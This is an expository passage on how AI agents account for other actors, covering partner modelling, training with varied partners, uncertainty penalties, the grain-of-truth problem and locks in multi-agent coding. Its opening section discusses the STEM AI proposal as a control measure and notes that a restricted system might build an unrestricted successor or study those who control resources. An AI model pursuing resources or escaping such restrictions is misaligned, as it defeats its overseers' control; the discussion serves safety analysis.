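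Another reason is that a ban on thinking about people may be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them. An inspector who could partly read a system's internal workings might be able to tell whether it was reasoning about proteins or people. The inspector would find it much harder to tell whether it was reasoning about how to help a person or how to manipulate one, since both use the same knowledge.

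*An overview of 11 proposals* describes a system of this kind called "STEM AI". Developers would train it only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its workings to make sure it considers nothing else. The system could still be very valuable, for example by helping to cure major diseases.

This approach considerably limits what a system can do. Such a system could not negotiate, teach or care for patients. It could not help work out how to make other AI systems act as people intend, because that requires thinking about people. *An overview of 11 proposals* warns that such a system might make the world more dangerous if its inventions made advanced AI easier to build but no safer. One possible answer is to concentrate on inventions that would help with safety, but it is unclear whether this would work.

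Keeping a system from modeling people also makes it harder to supervise. When people comment on how a system reasons, and not just on its answers, it learns about them from their comments. If developers judge only the answers, the system might develop ways of reasoning that nobody understands. Critics think good supervision is more likely to succeed than keeping a system ignorant of people. Supporters reply that the two approaches carry different risks, so it makes sense to work on both.

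The ignorance might also not last. *An overview of 11 proposals* points out that a system restricted to science might build another system without that restriction. A much more capable system that wanted more resources would also have a reason to study whoever controlled those resources, and it might learn quickly. The approach therefore seems most promising for systems with limited abilities and narrow tasks. It does not fit today's large language models, which learn about people from the text they train on.

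A system that has no model of people can also harm them by accident. If it only drew up a schedule for the dams, an engineer could notice the campsites and change the schedule before anyone opened the gates, but nobody would have that chance if the system operated the gates itself.

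## What makes agents take account of what they would leave out?

An agent may ignore another actor because it lacks information, because its training never rewarded it for considering others, or because the other actor is hard to predict. Each cause needs a different remedy, and benchmark scores seldom show which cause applies. A better test would repeat the same task and change only the other actor.

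### A paired test

For the robot with two corridors, the tester would run the same delivery in three versions: with nobody else in the building, with a colleague who uses only a corridor the robot never needs, and with a colleague who blocks corridor A often enough to change the best route. The empty building shows whether the robot can do the task at all and whether it takes corridor B out of habit. The second version shows whether a colleague's presence alone changes the robot's plans. Upreti and colleagues propose a similar check for language-model agents, whose behaviour should change after a relevant change but not after an irrelevant one.

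The tester would run both versions with a colleague twice, once with someone who keeps to a timetable and once with someone who comes and goes at random. To match the stakes, the punctual colleague would block corridor A half the time and the random one 65% of the time, the same rates as for the door and the people compared earlier. The tester would give the robot the timetable in the first case and the 65% figure in the second. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the colleague matters.

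| Explanation | Colleague with a timetable | Random colleague | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Robot plans around them | Robot ignores them | Making the colleague easier to predict |
| Training without other actors | Robot ignores them | Robot ignores them | Training alongside others |
| Missing information | Robot plans around them | Robot plans around them | Withholding the information |
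| Sensible economy | Robot plans around them | Robot ignores them if modelling them costs more than it saves | Raising the stakes |

A robot that finds it too hard to plan around the random colleague can at first look the same as one that is saving effort. Lengthening the delay from 20 seconds to 60 would distinguish them, because only the robot that was saving effort would then start to plan around the colleague.

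If the robot ignored one colleague in 20% of runs and the other in 40%, the tester would need about 80 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Telling agents to predict their partner

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) used a design close to this one. Two language-model agents, one playing a person and the other a robot, did 1,000 simulated household tasks together without sending messages. The researchers switched three aids on and off in every combination. The aids let agents see what their partner was doing when they were in the same room, pool what they knew about where objects were, and predict their partner's next action before choosing their own.

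Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models, from 38.2% to 28.1% of actions for DeepSeek V3.2. Pooling knowledge shortened tasks by up to 25%, with little effect on success for the three stronger models. But having to predict the partner lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons. It also made DeepSeek's tasks up to 44% longer.

The agents mentioned their partners far more often when they had to make predictions, but they performed worse, so mentions are a poor measure of whether an agent plans well around others. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents committed too early. An agent that expects its partner to fetch the plates may leave them, and then nobody fetches them. Making predictions lowered DeepSeek's score by 7.1 points, but by only 2.4 when it could also see its partner and pool knowledge.

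The instruction to predict also came with a list of the partner's abilities, and that list may have had its own effect. The researchers ran each combination only once, and never removed the partner or varied how predictable it was. Their results therefore don't show whether difficulty causes omissions, but they count against simply telling an agent to think about others.

### Training with varied partners

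Agents trained with copies of themselves often rely on habits that people do not share. Training them with a variety of partners should make this less likely. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an established method, Fictitious Co-Play, in which designers train several pairs of agents separately and keep copies from the start, middle and end of training. A new agent then practises with all of these copies. They differ in skill, but they may still divide the work in the same way.

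In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to invent practice partners for an agent. Each partner had a different strategy, and one, for example, was a cook who specialised in taking onions to the pot. The model wrote a program for each strategy, and a second model watched the program play to check that it behaved as described. The agent practised more often with the partners it found difficult.

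In *Overcooked*, the researchers tested each agent with four scripted partners it had never met. With its worst partner, the *PopGen* agent scored 31.2 on average, compared with 11.2 for the best rival method and zero for both self-play and Fictitious Co-Play. Most of the training partners in the last two methods fetched onions themselves, so the agent never learned to do it. However, the *PopGen* scores had a standard deviation of 44.6 over five training runs, so a single run could easily produce an agent that failed with some partners.

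Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of different strategies among eight training partners. With one or two strategies, every agent failed completely with at least one new partner. With three or more, the worst scores rose sharply, and average scores levelled off after four. The test partners were all programs, so these results do not show how well the agents would work with people.

More variety among training partners does not always help. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity*, created the most behaviourally varied set of *Overcooked* partners they could, and an agent trained with them coordinated worse with new partners. A set that helped the agent learn to infer what its partner was like was more useful. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that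 some agents trained with a population of partners, including those trained by Fictitious Co-Play, did worse when designers generated the partners differently.

The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained in many kitchens with many partners learned to adjust to its partner. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but took it to another pot if its partner was a beginner, to make sure at least one soup got cooked. Its training took 3 billion steps, not counting the training of its partners. Zhang and colleagues say that the variety of partners and kitchens in training still limits its performance.

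Language-model agents often train with a simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that replacing GPT-5.5 in this role with a smaller model trained to simulate users raised the agents' average score from 26.1 to 29.5 when they were tested with nine user models they had not trained with. A further change to the training raised it to 31.1. This suggests that the choice of simulated user matters, but all nine test users were models too.

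### Planning for several possibilities

An agent that knows how others behave can still plan badly if it considers only their most likely actions. It can instead choose the action a with the highest average value,

Σ_u P(u) U(a, u),

where u is a combination of actions by the others, P(u) is its probability and U(a, u) is the value of the result.

In the earlier Diplomacy example, three neighbours each attack with probability 0.3. Suppose that sending its armies away gains the agent two supply centres if nobody attacks and loses it two otherwise. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome, no attack, expects to gain two. But sending the armies away loses about 0.63 centres on average, so the agent should keep them at home.

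Instead of considering all million combinations of orders that six opponents might give, the agent can take a random sample of 100 and estimate the chance of an attack with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. However, a combination with probability 0.001 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample, so sampling can easily miss a rare disaster.

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent a separate program that estimates what its partner in a cooking game is doing. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be washing dishes or chopping, and steps towards the sink with probability 0.6 if washing and 0.1 if chopping. After one such step, the probability of washing is 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, and after two it is 0.97. The program gives its estimates to the language model, and interrupts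 the agent's plan when the partner acts in a way that conflicts with a confident estimate.

The interruptions matter because an agent can understand its partner without acting on that understanding. In an open kitchen, the new agent identified its partner's job with 79% accuracy and an older agent with 78%. But in 41% of decisions, the older agent identified the job correctly and still chose an unsuitable one for itself, compared with 20% for the new agent. With one group of partners, an agent that replanned every ten steps scored almost as much as the new agent, 1,490 points compared with 1,533, but it replanned 43 times per game while the new agent replanned twice.

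The gain was much smaller in a kitchen where the cooks depended closely on each other. The share of unsuitable choices there fell only from 47% to 42%. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also scored higher in most of the tests. The program chooses from a fixed list of jobs and assumes that its partner would carry out each one much as the agent would. A partner who did something not on the list would therefore confuse it. Goel and colleagues have not tested it with people.

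### Penalising plans that rely on guesses

Another remedy makes the planner avoid situations that its model doesn't understand. Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, introduced versions of this for agents that learn from recorded data and cannot experiment. MOReL ends an imagined plan with a penalty if it enters unfamiliar territory. MOPO subtracts a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

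r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where r is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Designers usually estimate u by training several models on the same data and measuring how much they disagree.

Suppose one model predicts that corridor A will take 9 seconds and another predicts 15, while both predict 16 for B. The average for A is 12, and the standard deviation is 3. With λ = 1, the planner treats A as if it took 15 seconds and chooses it. With λ = 2, it treats A as if it took 18 and chooses B.

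*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a larger penalty narrowed the gap between a simulated four-legged robot's performance in its model's predictions and its performance in the simulator, but also lowered the predicted reward. The penalty can therefore make predictions more accurate, but the agent may give up good plans along with bad ones.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this over-caution with a choice between two slot machines. The agent's records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the second, however good it is. Over 100 rounds, if the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the cautious agent wins 50 times on average, while an agent that tries the second machine for ten rounds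 and then stays with it wins 90 times. If the second machine pays out only 10% of the time, an agent that tries it for ten rounds and then returns to the first wins 46 times on average, only four fewer than the cautious agent.

The cautious approach chooses the policy π that does best under the worst plausible model m. Ni, Derman and their colleagues instead choose the policy that does best on average over the plausible models:

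- Worst case: max_π min_m J(π, m)
- Average: max_π E_m[J(π, m)]

Here J is the total reward the policy would earn if m were true. The method matched leading cautious algorithms across 33 sets of recorded data and beat the previous best results on seven of them. But averaging would be a poor way to decide if trying the second machine could kill someone.

Both approaches have a more basic weakness, because they consider only possibilities that at least one model includes. If no model includes people, every model will predict that corridor A takes 10 seconds, so the penalty will be zero.

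Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found this kind of failure in a simulated robot that pushes a block. They trained three models, then made the floor slippery without giving the models that information. The models' errors in predicting the block's position rose to 2.79 times their previous level, but their disagreement fell to 0.77 times. A change in lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The models used the pusher's speed and the block's position, but not how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so the slippery floor did not make their predictions diverge.

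Khan and Šiljak also measured how far each prediction was from what happened next. This error did rise, doubling on the slippery floor and increasing fivefold when the researchers unexpectedly shoved the block. A robot can therefore notice that its model is missing something by tracking these errors. But the warning comes only after the first error, which may be too late if the model has left out a person under the car.

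### Why no agent can have a complete model of the others

Including every possible way that others could behave, and letting experience decide between them, fails when the others are learning about the agent in the same way.

Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might each start by assuming that the other follows a fixed rule based only on the last round. Such a rule gives one of two moves for each of the four possible results of a round, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Each player uses the whole history of the game to work out which rule the other is following, and responds accordingly. But this means that neither player's own behaviour depends only on the last round, so neither is following any of the 16 rules that the other considers.

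Considering rules based on the last two rounds raises the number of rules to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 but does not solve the problem, because a player who learns which of these rules the other is following still uses the whole history. The best response to a set of strategies can always lie outside the set.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the others will really do, rather than leaving it out, the players' predictions eventually become accurate and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Such beliefs contain a "grain of truth". The grain-of-truth problem, as it became known, is the difficulty of finding a set of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and also contains the best responses to the strategies in it.

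*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. An agent can ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

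The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

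With such an oracle, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also showed that agents come close to a Nash equilibrium if they explore by repeatedly picking a possible world at random from their beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. So agents can in principle reason about each other without contradiction. But no ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one ever more closely, but this takes far too much computation to be practical for a robot.

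### Treating the missing part as unknown

A real agent's model of others will always be incomplete, so its planner needs to allow for what is missing. A simple way is to reserve a probability ε for events that the model does not include.

This changes the agent's choice only if such events would be worse for some plans than for others. Adding the same allowance to both corridors would leave their order unchanged. But suppose corridor A is too narrow for the robot to turn round, so that an unexpected obstacle would cost 100 seconds there and only 20 in corridor B. The robot then compares

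- A: 10 + 100ε
- B: 16 + 20ε

and should prefer B if ε is greater than 0.075. It does not need to know whether the obstacle will be a person, a ladder or a wet floor. It can estimate ε from how often its trips have gone wrong for reasons its model could not explain. If that happened on 10 of the last 100 trips, it should use B.

A planner like this favours plans that it can stop or reverse, and it has a reason to observe before it acts. But if ε is too large, it may become over-cautious, like a robot that freezes in a crowd. Past surprises are also a poor guide to rare disasters. The designers still have to estimate how bad an unmodelled event could be.

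The agent can also investigate what it doesn't know. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot planner that treats missing knowledge about objects and the effects of actions as hypotheses. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built a similar system for language-model agents. When something unexpected happens, the system proposes explanations and tests them, and it plans with an explanation only after independent evidence supports it. It can narrow or drop that explanation after later failures.

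In the simulated household ALFWorld, agents that could use learned rules succeeded more often than similar agents that couldn't. The success rate rose from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. Those rules were about objects. A rule about a colleague would be harder to test, because she might change her behaviour in response to the experiment.

### Keeping track of others outside the model

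Designers can also store information about other actors in a separate record. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes agents that each keep a structured record of what their collaborators know and intend. An engineer can inspect such a record, which is difficult to do with beliefs inside a neural network.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) went further and hid the history from the language model. A separate program calculates the probabilities, and the language model chooses an action from those alone. In the tiger problem, for example, the program would give an 85% probability that the tiger is on one side after one growl from that side, and 97% after two. The researchers report better results on this problem and on a simulated cyberattack. However, someone has to give the program a list of the possible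 hidden states and their probabilities. If that list omits another actor, the language model cannot detect the omission from the history, because it is never given the history.

A record is also useless if the agent does not read it, as happened with the messages in ParallACT. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moved responsibility for consulting records from the agents to the software that runs them. A leading agent divides a programming project among several workers, which write two kinds of record instead of sending each other ordinary messages.

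One is a note about a piece of code, such as a warning that a function returns nothing if a user does not exist. The software shows it to any worker that opens the relevant code. The other is a contract, which gives a function's name, how to use it and what it returns. Other workers can start writing code that relies on the function before it exists. When its author submits the finished function, the software compares it with the contract and rejects it if they clearly differ. If the contract changes, workers that rely on it cannot finish until they have read the new version.

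The researchers tested this on three sets of projects with five language models. The *AECP* team's average share of tests passed was 0.521, compared with 0.471 for a single agent, a relative gain of 10.6%. Its relative gain over a team that exchanged ordinary messages was 28.2%, and it finished 16.5% faster than that team. But it used 46% more tokens than a single agent, and with Claude Opus 4.8 it scored only slightly higher than a single agent on one set of projects (0.68 compared with 0.65) and slightly lower on another (0.70 compared with 0.71).

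A single agent did best on easy projects. When Xue and colleagues let the leading agent choose the team's size, it assigned 39 of 104 projects to one worker. This cut the time by 18.6% without lowering the average score. The checks examine the form of the code without running it, so a function declared to return a list of prices would pass even if the prices were wrong.

### Locks and taking turns

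File locks are simpler still. An agent must request a file before changing it, and the software makes the others wait until it has finished. This prevents lost updates even if no agent models the others.

A lock can make agents wait. Suppose two agents each have 10 minutes of work. If both need the same file throughout, a lock doubles the total time from 10 minutes to 20. If each needs it for only 2 minutes, the delay is at most 2 minutes. With 100 agents that each need the file for 2 minutes, the last one waits more than three hours. Two agents can also block each other permanently if each holds a file that the other needs, so the software has to impose an order on requests or cancel one of them.

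Even with locks, the finished code may not fit together, because one agent can change a function in one file while another, working in a different file, relies on the old version. Taking turns on the whole project helps, as it did in ParallACT. Xue and colleagues compared *AECP* with a team whose members worked separately while a manager merged and tested their code one piece at a time. The *AECP* team scored 8.5% higher and took 24.9% less time.

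Locks and contracts work only if everyone who can change something uses the same software. A company can require its coding agents to request a file, but people walk into corridor A without requesting it, so a robot there still has to predict their movements or leave room for error.
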